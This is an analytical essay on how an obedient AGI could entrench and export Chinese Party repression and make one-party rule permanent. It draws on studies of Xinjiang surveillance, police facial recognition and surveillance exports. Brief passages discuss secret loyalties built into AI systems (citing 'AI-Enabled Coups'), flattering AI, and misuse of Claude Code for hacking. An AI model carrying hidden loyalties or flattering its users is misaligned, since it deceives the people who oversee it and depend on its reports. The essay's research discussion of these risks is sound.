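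Officials used the app to record personal details such as the colour of someone's car and their height to the centimetre. They also used it to report suspicious behaviour and to receive instructions to investigate people the platform had flagged. The platform tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles. It could flag someone for using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to another person or leaving their home area without police permission. The app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with habits such as avoiding the front door. Officers also received instructions to investigate people whose relatives had foreign links or had got a new phone number. The government justified the system as counter-terrorism, but Human Rights Watch concluded that many, perhaps most, of these behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism.

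In this version, from November 2017, software collected much of the data and made some crude predictions, while people did most of the other work. Officials visited homes, asked families whether they owned exercise equipment and typed in the answers. The system produced lists of suspects, whom officials evaluated for detention.

The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and let their superiors follow their work. An official who wanted to leave a harmless neighbour alone would have had to explain the unfinished task. This matters for the argument about refusal because software can make enforcers more obedient long before it can replace them.

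Human Rights Watch never logged in to the app or connected to the platform's servers. Its analysis is therefore good evidence of what the designers wanted officials to look for, but it can't show how many people the platform flagged, how often those flags were wrong or how many detentions would have happened without the platform.

The case also shows that the Party doesn't need anything like AGI to repress a region severely. After protests in Tibet in 2008 and riots in Xinjiang's capital in 2009, the government recruited more police and expanded surveillance in these minority regions. AGI would mainly reduce the labor that such repression requires. China has about a hundred times as many people as the group targeted in Xinjiang, and watching all of them this closely would take an enormous number of officials. An obedient AGI could do much of their work. It is less certain that the Party would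 want to treat the Han majority this way, but Human Rights Watch found that police elsewhere in China were planning and building systems on the same basic design.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Xinjiang is an extreme case, so evidence from the rest of the country is a better guide to ordinary repression. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 incidents of local unrest (protests, demands and threats) from news reports between 2014 and 2020, then searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition by police and other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

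Police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), facial-recognition contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI caused protests. The economists got round this by using the weather, which the police can't influence. Some weather makes unrest more likely, particularly on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. If AI suppresses unrest, the same weather should lead to fewer incidents in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

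The study found that one extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone didn't reduce it, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run local governments.

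The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. In the simplest analysis it falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, though it passes when the economists control for population. Censorship also makes it hard to count unrest from news reports. The economists reply that censors generally leave local unrest alone, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

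"AI-tocracy" also found direct evidence that AI replaces enforcers. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. Repression can also help pay for AI development. Firms that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and much of the extra software was for commercial customers.

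Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their study measures the average effect of facial recognition, which can't judge what a person intends. That effect can't be extrapolated to AGI, because it might grow steeply once software could understand private conversations, or level off once the police could already identify everyone who joined a protest.

### Cameras, arrests and hospital beds

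Xu tested his theory on an older technology, Golden Shield. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity-card scanners in hotels, stations and internet cafés. A later phase added networks of street cameras. Because some places finished each phase before others, he could compare changes in policing between counties that had the system and counties that did not yet have it.

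Counties in the roughly 40 prefectures that finished the first phase by 2005 later spent 4 to 12 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the estimation method. The central government paid for most of the surveillance system, so this was extra spending on ordinary policing. In the 660 pilot counties for street cameras, police detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per county per year. The average was 0.13, and Xu describes the change as almost a doubling.

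Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the finished system. The combined shortfall in welfare, agriculture and education was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending, so Xu argues that counties were not simply moving money to the police. Counties that piloted street cameras had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than he would have expected without the cameras. These findings fit his theory that a government with better information about its opponents has less need to please everyone else.

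The prisoner records are incomplete and come from a US congressional commission that relies on lists compiled by human rights groups. The gap between pilot counties and others had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, but his data don't show which. If people were hiding, an AI that could read every message would probably find many of them and arrests would rise again, whereas it would find fewer if most dissidents had already been arrested.

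Xu found that better information led to more spending on police, while Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition led to less police hiring. The studies measure different things, but a plausible explanation for both results is that a database that identifies more suspects creates more work for officers, while software that also does the identifying takes over some of that work.

Xu later ran experiments comparing surveillance by people with digital surveillance. According to the summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both kinds discouraged political participation. He concluded that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much public resistance because it is less intrusive. Public anger may therefore do little to limit more capable systems.

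### The missing evidence on language models

None of these studies covers language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Human Rights Watch examined an app from 2017, Xu's records of arrests end that year, and the unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020.

Language models could take over much of the analysis that still needs people. Golden Shield's internet monitoring relied on keyword searches, which catch a banned phrase but can miss a sarcastic remark or a coded invitation to a protest. A model that takes context into account could process everything a person writes and summarize their opinions for the police.

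Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the Party was already using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, but did not say how much of this involved language models. Its detailed example was Xinjiang, where the surveillance systems predate modern chatbots. Amodei's essay of January 2026 also cites the repression of Uyghurs. Both claims could well be true of language models, but they come from an interested party and are weaker evidence than an app that outside engineers took apart. Police contracts for language models would be better evidence, like the contracts the economists used to trace facial recognition.

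### Whether AI would mislead the Party

One objection is that more AI might leave the Party less well informed. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace make this case in *Spirals of Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* article. Democratic leaders learn what people want, often painfully, through elections, newspapers and protests. Autocrats suppress these signals, so they may hope to use an algorithm to learn whether the public is content without the risk of letting people speak freely.

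An autocracy's algorithms learn from data that the regime has already distorted. In a democracy, people can notice and protest when a hiring algorithm discriminates against their racial group, but in an autocracy bias is harder to see, particularly for the people at the top. Farrell and colleagues, quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, argue that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies.

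Even before AI, repression could worsen a dictator's decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, an economics working paper, presents a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He then values his subordinates' loyalty more than their competence, and makes worse decisions. The paper cites Mao's Great Leap Forward, the industrial and farming campaign that ended in famine, as one example of a disastrous policy that better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop.

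An obedient AGI might partly solve the problem of officials misreporting to their superiors. It would have no career to protect, and it could check a governor's harvest report against satellite pictures and bank records. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) otherwise favours an American lead but expects superintelligence to help a centrally planned economy avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward.

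An obedient AI would tell a ruler the truth only if he wanted to hear it, and he may prefer agreement. Marcus's *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* describes a Princeton study in which flattering AI made people more certain of beliefs that were far from reality. The study wasn't about dictators, but they have more power than most users to demand flattery. The officials who choose and adjust the model may also prevent it from contradicting official doctrine.

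Farrell and colleagues argue well against the idea that AI will automatically make the Party wise, but this is little reason to fear repression less, because the regime's mistakes fall on the people it punishes. Xinjiang's platform looked for suspects using criteria as flimsy as a relative's new phone number, and its weakness at detecting terrorists did not help anyone in the camps. Xu notes that indiscriminate repression deters people less than targeted repression does and can provoke a backlash. Badly informed AI might therefore make the Party's rule both less stable and more brutal.

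### Whether a secure Party would relax

OscarD raises the opposite possibility, that AI could make the Party so secure that it had less reason to repress anyone, because rulers need harsh repression only while they fear losing power. If everyone knew that overthrowing the government was impossible, its leaders could ignore dissident speech and perhaps some protests. Tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, so the government would have less need to police opinions in advance.

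Xu's theory gives some support to the idea that the Party would repress its citizens less if it no longer feared them, because in his account rulers arrest radicals to prevent uprisings. But they pay for welfare for the same reason, so the Party might also cut welfare.

OscarD himself replies that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed, even when firmly in control, and that free speech is worth much less when it can't change anything. He still thinks a Party with superintelligence might allow somewhat more personal freedom than it does now, but he is far from confident.

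China's history gives limited support to the idea that the Party would ease repression if it feared its citizens less. Human Rights Watch describes cycles of harsh repression under the Party, with occasional periods of relative relaxation. After 1979 the old controls on where people lived and worked loosened, largely because a market economy needed workers who could move. The Party still feared its citizens, as it showed in 1989, and it then began rebuilding its ability to watch them. AI could remove the economic pressure that led to the loosening. In Xinjiang the authorities were able to restrict each person's movement according to how dangerous they seemed, while still letting most workers travel to their jobs.

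Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, regard increased surveillance and suppression of civil rights as the most significant change in Chinese politics between Xi's rise in late 2012 and the pandemic. Xi tightened control even as he became more powerful, and in 2018 he removed the limit on presidential terms. But Deng and colleagues also describe the tightening as a response to rights lawyers and non-governmental organisations, so Xi may still have felt threatened. No ruler has yet had the kind of security that OscarD imagines, so there is no historical evidence of how one would behave.

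A more serious difficulty is that AI would probably make repression easier for years before it made the Party completely secure, while its leaders were still afraid. In the working paper's model, each act of repression also makes losing power later worse for the ruler, which is a reason to continue. If the Party ever relaxed, it would do so after the years when it had the strongest incentive to use these tools.

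The argument that a secure Party would repress people less also assumes that it represses them only to stay in power. In Xinjiang the authorities forced detainees to undergo political indoctrination, and Xi has pushed to "Sinicize" religion, bringing it under closer Party control. If the aim is partly to change what people believe, the Party would still have a motive for repression once it was secure, and personal AI companions could make indoctrination much cheaper.

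## Coercion beyond China's borders

Repression inside China does not directly harm people in other countries, so a safe AGI in the Party's hands would harm them only if the Party used it abroad. Advocates of racing tend not to distinguish three ways it might do so. The Party could conquer other powers or dictate terms to them. It could get its way more often in existing disputes, such as those over Taiwan or trade. Or it could sell its tools of repression to other governments and persuade them to adopt its rules. Conquest would require an enormous lead in AI, whereas Chinese firms already export surveillance AI even though China trails in AI overall.

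### What a decisive lead would take

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, this may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, because a dominant state might also have to be safe from any attack others could launch, now or later.

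For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its industry to Germany, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wrote there that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

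The faster AI strengthens armed forces, the larger the military advantage from a given lead. If AI doubles the strength of the leading country's armed forces every *d* months, and a rival gets each improvement *L* months later, the leader's advantage from AI is a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a six-month lead, that factor is about 1.4 if strength doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month.

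China spends almost $300 billion a year on defence, and the United States spent $810 billion in 2023, according to an article partly reprinted in *What Does China Want?*, a post in the newsletter Pekingnology. Measured by spending, China with a six-month lead would be about half as strong as the United States if its strength doubled every year, and more than twenty times as strong if it doubled every month. Spending probably understates China's strength, since wages are lower there.

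Amodei fears something like monthly doubling, because each generation of AI can help to design and train the next. The leader might pull further ahead until nobody could catch up. In January 2026 he wrote that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code and was speeding up work on its next models, and that a generation able to build its successor without human help might be only one or two years away. He cited METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, which had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50 per cent reliability, tasks that take people about four hours. Three years earlier, he said, AI could barely write a line of code.

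In April 2026 the makers of Firefox, who had access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. This is good evidence that models are improving fast, but weaker evidence that they can improve themselves without people. Most of the evidence also comes from a company that sells these models.

### How far behind China is

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leading developer would be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything. The actual gap looks closer to the second case, although the leading American laboratories keep their best models' weights secret. Smuggled chips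 and distillation may partly explain why the gap is not larger, but Anthropic also credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent.

The gap in chips is much wider. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Computing power is also needed for the experiments that produce better methods, so the company expects an advantage in chips to lead to an advantage in ideas.

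The Party could gain a decisive advantage from AGI only if China overtook the United States just before or during a period of very rapid improvement. If AI progress feeds on itself, the country that starts with the most computing power should pull away, and in 2026 that country is the United States. If progress doesn't feed on itself, a lead of several months won't give anyone world domination. China might overtake the United States if it stole a finished system, if its researchers found a far more efficient method, or if the United States paused for longer than its lead. The fear of Chinese conquest is therefore a fairly good argument against a long American pause that China doesn't join, but a weaker argument for going faster than is needed to stay ahead.

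### Electricity and the speed of armies

A better AI model also does not guarantee a better army. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which it treats as the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after people have changed other things to make use of it.

Armed forces took decades to make those changes. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. People also failed to foresee what electricity would do. In 1911 a magazine imagined that in the warfare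 of 1950, waves of electricity would consume everything for hundreds of miles. In practice, electricity mattered because it carried messages, helped aim guns and powered weapons factories.

Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that they rely on a single historical case, electricity, that some AI systems can act autonomously as electricity could not, and that countries may now adopt new technologies faster.

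Ding, a political scientist, made the argument again in May 2026 in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He was responding to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new model's military abilities within weeks. He says the company's source for this claim was a discussion of how the war in Ukraine has sped up weapons development, and that people have overhyped AI's role in drones. He also thinks the predicted date of AGI keeps getting later. In January 2025 Amodei warned of AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's May 2026 paper gave the date as 2028.

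Ding concedes that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern, but he doubts it would do so quickly. His example is a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the environment it worked in. An army would have to reorganise on a far larger scale.

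A reader commented below the newsletter that Ding had barely considered the possibility of massive, rapid improvement. The comment is fair, because AGI, unlike electricity, could do much of the intellectual work of its own adoption, such as writing software, planning training and helping to design weapons. But somebody would still have to build the weapons, test them in bad weather and persuade admirals to trust them.

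The delay will probably depend on how much of a weapon is software. A state could use a new hacking tool almost at once, as the attackers who misused Claude Code did, but it would need factories to build a million drones. Amodei himself expects many of AI's effects on society to arrive a few years after the technology. That is much later than "weeks" but well before the 2050s. If he is right, a country several months behind would usually have time to respond, and a conqueror would need a lead of years in everything except cyberattack.

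### Nuclear weapons

Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker with powerful AI. The attacker might find and destroy the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. It might also take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, without there ever being an obvious moment when a nuclear response would make sense. And a government might not dare to start a nuclear war over a drone invasion.

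He does not claim that any of this would work, only that the stakes are too high to count on it failing. But the technical attacks would have to succeed almost completely. If an attacker destroyed nine submarines out of ten, the tenth could still destroy several cities. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book argued that the United States would probably not have gambled for world domination at a 50 per cent risk of being destroyed. A Party leadership that cares most about staying in power would presumably want much better odds than that.

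The doubt about whether a government would dare to respond is more serious, because it can arise without any new technology. It applies most to countries that rely on an American promise to defend them, such as Japan and South Korea. An American president might risk less to stop the seizure of a small island near Okinawa than to stop an invasion of Hawaii. So if deterrence weakened, it would probably weaken first in China's neighbourhood, and Beijing could exploit that even if it couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed country.

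Amodei recommends that democracies with nuclear weapons make them harder to disable, which they could do without speeding up AI. He also says that defences against AI weapons will require AI of comparable power. If so, a country that wants to be safe from conquest must not fall far behind, but it doesn't need a large lead. An unusually large lead might even be dangerous, since a government in either Beijing or Washington that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to use it first.

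### Leverage without a lead

China can put pressure on its neighbours without being ahead in AI. It already does so through its size, navy and market, and a capable AI would make all three more useful. A system six months behind the best American one could still find weaknesses in Taiwan's power grid, plan a blockade or work out which foreign companies a trade ban would hurt most. The United States could have the better model and still lose a contest a hundred miles from the Chinese coast.

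Anthropic concedes that China could make up for having slightly less capable AI if it put that AI to use more quickly and persuaded other countries to adopt its cheap products. In 2025 Amodei had argued that if the two countries' AI systems were equally good, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and that its large industrial base would help it take a commanding lead.

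Ding disputes this in ChinAI. He finds that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy, which he calls its "diffusion deficit". For instance, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, staff and facilities efficiently between its military and civilian industry, despite official campaigns to combine them.

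Ding's history of electricity is less reassuring on this point than his figures on cloud computing. According to Ding and Dafoe, much of electricity's military value came through mass production. Britain had 154 aircraft at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. If AI also matters mainly through factories, China's industrial base gives it a considerable advantage. But they think the armies that gain most will be those with a broad pool of engineers to draw on who know how to apply AI, and Russia's experience supports this. Its navy had good submarines before the First World War, but its army had so few radios and trained operators that German forces could read its marching orders at Tannenberg in 1914, where they captured 100,000 men.

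China could exert economic pressure through infrastructure. *Techno-Authoritarianism*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of technology projects abroad, as an attempt to rely less on foreign companies while making more of the world rely on Chinese ones. A country whose hospitals and tax office ran on Chinese data centres would hesitate to offend Beijing. Downloaded models give Beijing much less leverage. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

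Cheaper products, better cyberdefence and more missiles in Taiwan would address these problems more directly than a longer American lead in research would.

### What Beijing wants

How far the Party would use such power depends on its aims, which specialists dispute. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) draws on a large collection of Party documents, including leaders' memoirs and senior officials' daily records, to argue that China has been trying to displace the United States in stages, changing its strategy whenever its view of American power changed. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, it quietly tried to weaken American influence in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to build its own influence there. Since Brexit and the election of Donald Trump in 2016, it has pursued both aims worldwide. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White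 House, expects a Chinese order in Asia to include control of Taiwan, the departure of American troops from Japan and Korea, and deference from China's neighbours.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?*, which draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. They traced how official sources use phrases such as "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States", and concluded that China is a status quo power, mostly concerned with the stability of its regime. They say its claims are limited and go back at least to the nineteenth century. China's list of claims did not grow as its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

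One objection is that governments don't announce plans for domination. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in a published letter, says the study shows China's stated aims rather than its actual ones. The newsletter Pekingnology defends the approach because Beijing teaches the same message to its own schoolchildren, which makes it hard to contradict later. But one of the newsletter's readers argued that official language would probably look the same whether or not China sought domination, since Imperial Japan also described its empire as a defence against Western imperialism.

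The letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) include a different criticism. Even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has acted more often and accepted more risk as its power has grown, as its clashes with neighbours show. This matters more for the argument about AGI than whether Beijing is sincere, because it requires no secret plan. A government that has wanted Taiwan since 1949 may decide to act once it has a much stronger military.

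The two camps are closer than they first appear. Both accept that Beijing wants Taiwan, which Kang and colleagues include among China's limited aims, so even limited aims threaten the people who live there. Doshi expects China to dominate Asia and parts of the developing world, but he studies how a rising state displaces a stronger one short of war. Neither account is evidence of a plan to conquer the world. But both describe a China that the United States could resist, and there is no record of how the Party would behave if nobody could resist it.

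Beijing says it wants every government to be left alone. It defends "cyber sovereignty", which the Atlantic Council describes as a state's claimed right to protect its political system, decide what content is acceptable and govern access to the internet within its borders. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their social system, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. Wang Yi, the Party's senior diplomat, calls the emergence of several centres of power a prevailing trend. Taken at its word, Beijing's position promises a good deal to other governments but nothing to the people they rule. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* casts doubt on this position, noting that China has blocked serious attempts to reform the UN Security Council and tries to write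 Party principles into international documents.

Some critics of Amodei go further and argue that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is authoritarian, because a government can be brutal at home and leave its neighbours alone. They add that treating a cautious state as an enemy can make it arm itself, which then seems to confirm the original fear. American strategists sometimes also separate authoritarianism from aggression. Kang and colleagues quote a passage in which Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official under Trump, writes that a coalition against China may need to include governments that aren't democratic.

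The distinction is sound, but the form of government still matters. Repressive rulers tend to get poor advice, which can start wars. Obedient AI could remove another restraint, because a leader whose army consisted largely of machines would have fewer deaths to justify to soldiers' families. That is a reason to worry more about an authoritarian China with AGI than about the China of today. It applies to any ruler whom voters and soldiers can no longer restrain, and it does not show that Beijing would attack a country over which it has no claim.

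### Exporting surveillance and rules

The best evidence of harm abroad concerns trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the economists who studied police cameras inside China, finds that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country, and that its advantage is larger in surveillance AI than in other frontier technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import the technology and more likely to buy it from China. They are especially likely to buy it after domestic unrest, as Chinese police departments were.

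In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no such political pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technology from China. This makes it less likely that autocracies simply buy whatever China sells because it is cheap.

The imports also coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. But a president who plans to ignore the next election might both buy cameras and weaken the courts, so the cameras may not have caused the decline. The economists say only that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, told Congress that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, but the count doesn't show how they use it.

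Some scholars doubt that technology carries political values with it. Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, examine the fear that China will spread authoritarianism through internet technical standards. In a passage quoted by ChinAI, they compare this fear with the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, so they see no reason why an internet built to Chinese preferences should make governments repressive if they weren't already. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise says that authoritarian countries have learned to use the internet to deepen their political control.

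This argument works well for cables and protocols, which carry dissidents' messages along with everyone else's, but less well for facial recognition systems built for police. It also leaves out governments that are partway to authoritarianism, such as the weak democracies in the trade data, where a new tool seems most likely to change what a government can get away with. Even there, the government has to want to use it that way. Police in a country with independent courts might use Chinese cameras only against ordinary crime.

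Rules may spread separately from equipment. Hulvey, a political scientist, analysed texts from UN cybersecurity negotiations and ran an experiment with diplomats. She found that liberal states reacted against China's leadership more than against the state-centred values it was promoting, while other states kept supporting it. Because many international bodies decide by majority, she warns that liberal opposition may not stop China from turning its preferences into rules.

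None of this requires China to lead in AI. Chinese firms built their export business while American models were ahead, and a police ministry doesn't need the best product to identify protesters. In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models are a year or two ahead, and Chinese companies still sell AI to a narrow group of autocracies.

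## Whether AGI could make one-party rule permanent

The harms described so far could all end, since a police state can fall and a government that has bought Chinese cameras can take them down. Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear that AGI could make one-party rule permanent, because a ruler with obedient machines might never lose power.

Researchers call permanent one-party rule a form of value lock-in, in which nobody can displace one set of values or rulers, perhaps ever. Because nobody can observe whether a regime will last forever, they often define lock-in as a very high probability that it will last an extremely long time. A regime's age is poor evidence of lock-in. China's Qing dynasty ruled for 268 years, then fell within about four months of a mutiny in Wuchang in 1911.

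Making a regime permanent is much harder than making it last longer. Suppose a regime could fall in six independent ways, each with a 0.5 per cent chance in any year. It would have an even chance of lasting 23 years. If AI removed five of the six risks, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 138 years. To give it an even chance of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to cut the total risk to about 0.07 per cent a year.

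In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts some kinds of lock-in as existential catastrophes, alongside human extinction, because each would lock humanity into a bad set of futures. In an "unrecoverable dystopia", unlike extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord described one version to the interviewer Andy Fitch as "a world in chains", under a totalitarian regime with global power. He said this may still sound technologically impossible, but that certain trends we see today would not need to change much to bring it about.

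Unlike extinction, lock-in leaves people alive, and some of them might live well. Permanent Party rule would be a dystopia in Ord's sense only if life under it had little value, and permanence alone doesn't establish that.

### How earlier regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. He starts from four ways a ruling group can lose power, listed in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or it loses confidence in itself.

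Nazi Germany ended because foreign armies conquered it. Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and would probably have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. That is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944, but by then he was losing the war.

Caplan thinks revolt was less of a danger than people suppose. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they starved millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Soldiers can still bring down a government by changing sides, as Romania's did in December 1989. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days.

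Succession did more to change the Soviet Union and China. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some critics of Stalin publish, which demoralised loyal Communists everywhere. His colleagues removed him and ended public discussion of the Party's mistakes, but they did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became harder to find as leaders. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms grew beyond his control. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power after a brief struggle following Mao's death in 1976. He played down Maoist ideology and in effect returned farming to private hands.

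Caplan attributes these changes of heart to the existence of freer and richer countries. Senior officials were the people most likely to see the difference firsthand, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by sealing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then learn little from abroad and fall behind. Eventually it might become so weak that foreigners could remove it at little risk.

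The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan says. Few such regimes have existed, and the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that he counts them as roughly one case.

Today's Party also differs from the regimes he studied. He defines totalitarian governments as those that try to remake how people think and behave, and authoritarian ones as those that mainly want to stay in power. He thinks Deng moved China from totalitarian to authoritarian rule. Authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time, partly because many provide enough prosperity that their citizens can see foreign countries without much disillusionment. The Party therefore had a fairly durable form of rule before it had any AI.

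### How AI might remove each danger

One danger to one-party rule is the ruler's death. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Xi Jinping turned 73 in June 2026, so unless AI greatly speeds up research on ageing, the Party will face a succession within a few decades at most.

AI could also help a ruler choose his heirs. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because the police could already contain ordinary dissidents. He thought the dangerous people were secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and he expected a regime to look for them with brain scans or genetic tests. Writing in 2008, he did not consider software that could analyse everything an official had written over thirty years and estimate what the official believed. Such software now looks more feasible than a brain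 scan for disloyalty, although ambitious officials would learn to keep their doubts out of their writing.

AGI could make succession more dangerous in one respect. When the ruler dies, whoever can give orders to an obedient system may control the army, the police and the archives at once. Rivals would have more reason to fight over that control than over a seat on a committee. The ruler could instruct the system to recognise only a successor chosen by fixed rules, but it would then have to refuse orders from the most powerful living people in the country.

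Officials and engineers might try to take power from a Party leader while he is still alive. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warn that somebody could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that others believe is loyal to them. A leader who replaced a million soldiers with AI would depend heavily on the few people who trained the AI and could inspect it.

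AI would protect one-party rule from defecting soldiers and popular revolt mostly by replacing people, as the section on repression described. The physical machines needed for this do not yet exist.

AGI could weaken Caplan's dilemma about foreign rivals. A closed country stagnates because its people can't borrow foreign ideas, but millions of AI systems could do research inside it. They could read everything published abroad without coming to admire how foreigners live. The country would still need chips, energy and raw materials, so it might trade with the world while letting very few people travel.

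Beliefs could drift among the public as well as among leaders. According to the EA Forum, Ord divides dystopias into "undesired" ones that nobody wants, "enforced" ones that some people want and "desired" ones that most people want. The forum's entry says North Korea is arguably a real, local example of an enforced dystopia. If AI companions could change opinions as thoroughly as Amodei fears, an enforced dystopia might become a desired one. Caplan notes that a regime with a docile population would have little need for brutality. Such a regime would also be harder to end, because few people would want to end it.

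### The argument that AGI makes lock-in feasible

A regime that removed these dangers one at a time would last longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), arguing that AGI would make it technologically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has four steps.

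1. **Preserve the goals.** A written constitution is an imperfect record of what its founders wanted, because later judges have to guess how it applies to cases nobody foresaw. Founders with AGI could store AI systems that understood their intentions, and their successors could consult those systems about new cases. A digital file doesn't age, and anyone can copy it exactly.
2. **Correct errors.** The institution could keep copies in many places and compare them regularly. If one system began to behave differently from the others, it could be replaced with a stored version.
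3. **Enforce through AI.** Human organisations drift because each generation of staff brings its own beliefs and ambitions. AGI could do all their jobs, including policing the institution itself, so no post would have to go to someone with other loyalties.
4. **Leave no rival.** The institution would need enough economic and military power that nobody outside it could overthrow it. If a large majority of the world's powers set it up and equipped it to defend itself, few threats would remain.

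Keeping several independent copies of the goals strengthens the second step, because a majority of them is unlikely to be corrupted at once. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a given year, and the institution follows the majority. With five copies, the chance that three or more are corrupted in the same year is about one in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance that a majority is corrupted is about one in two billion. The institution could repair damaged copies every year so that errors don't accumulate.

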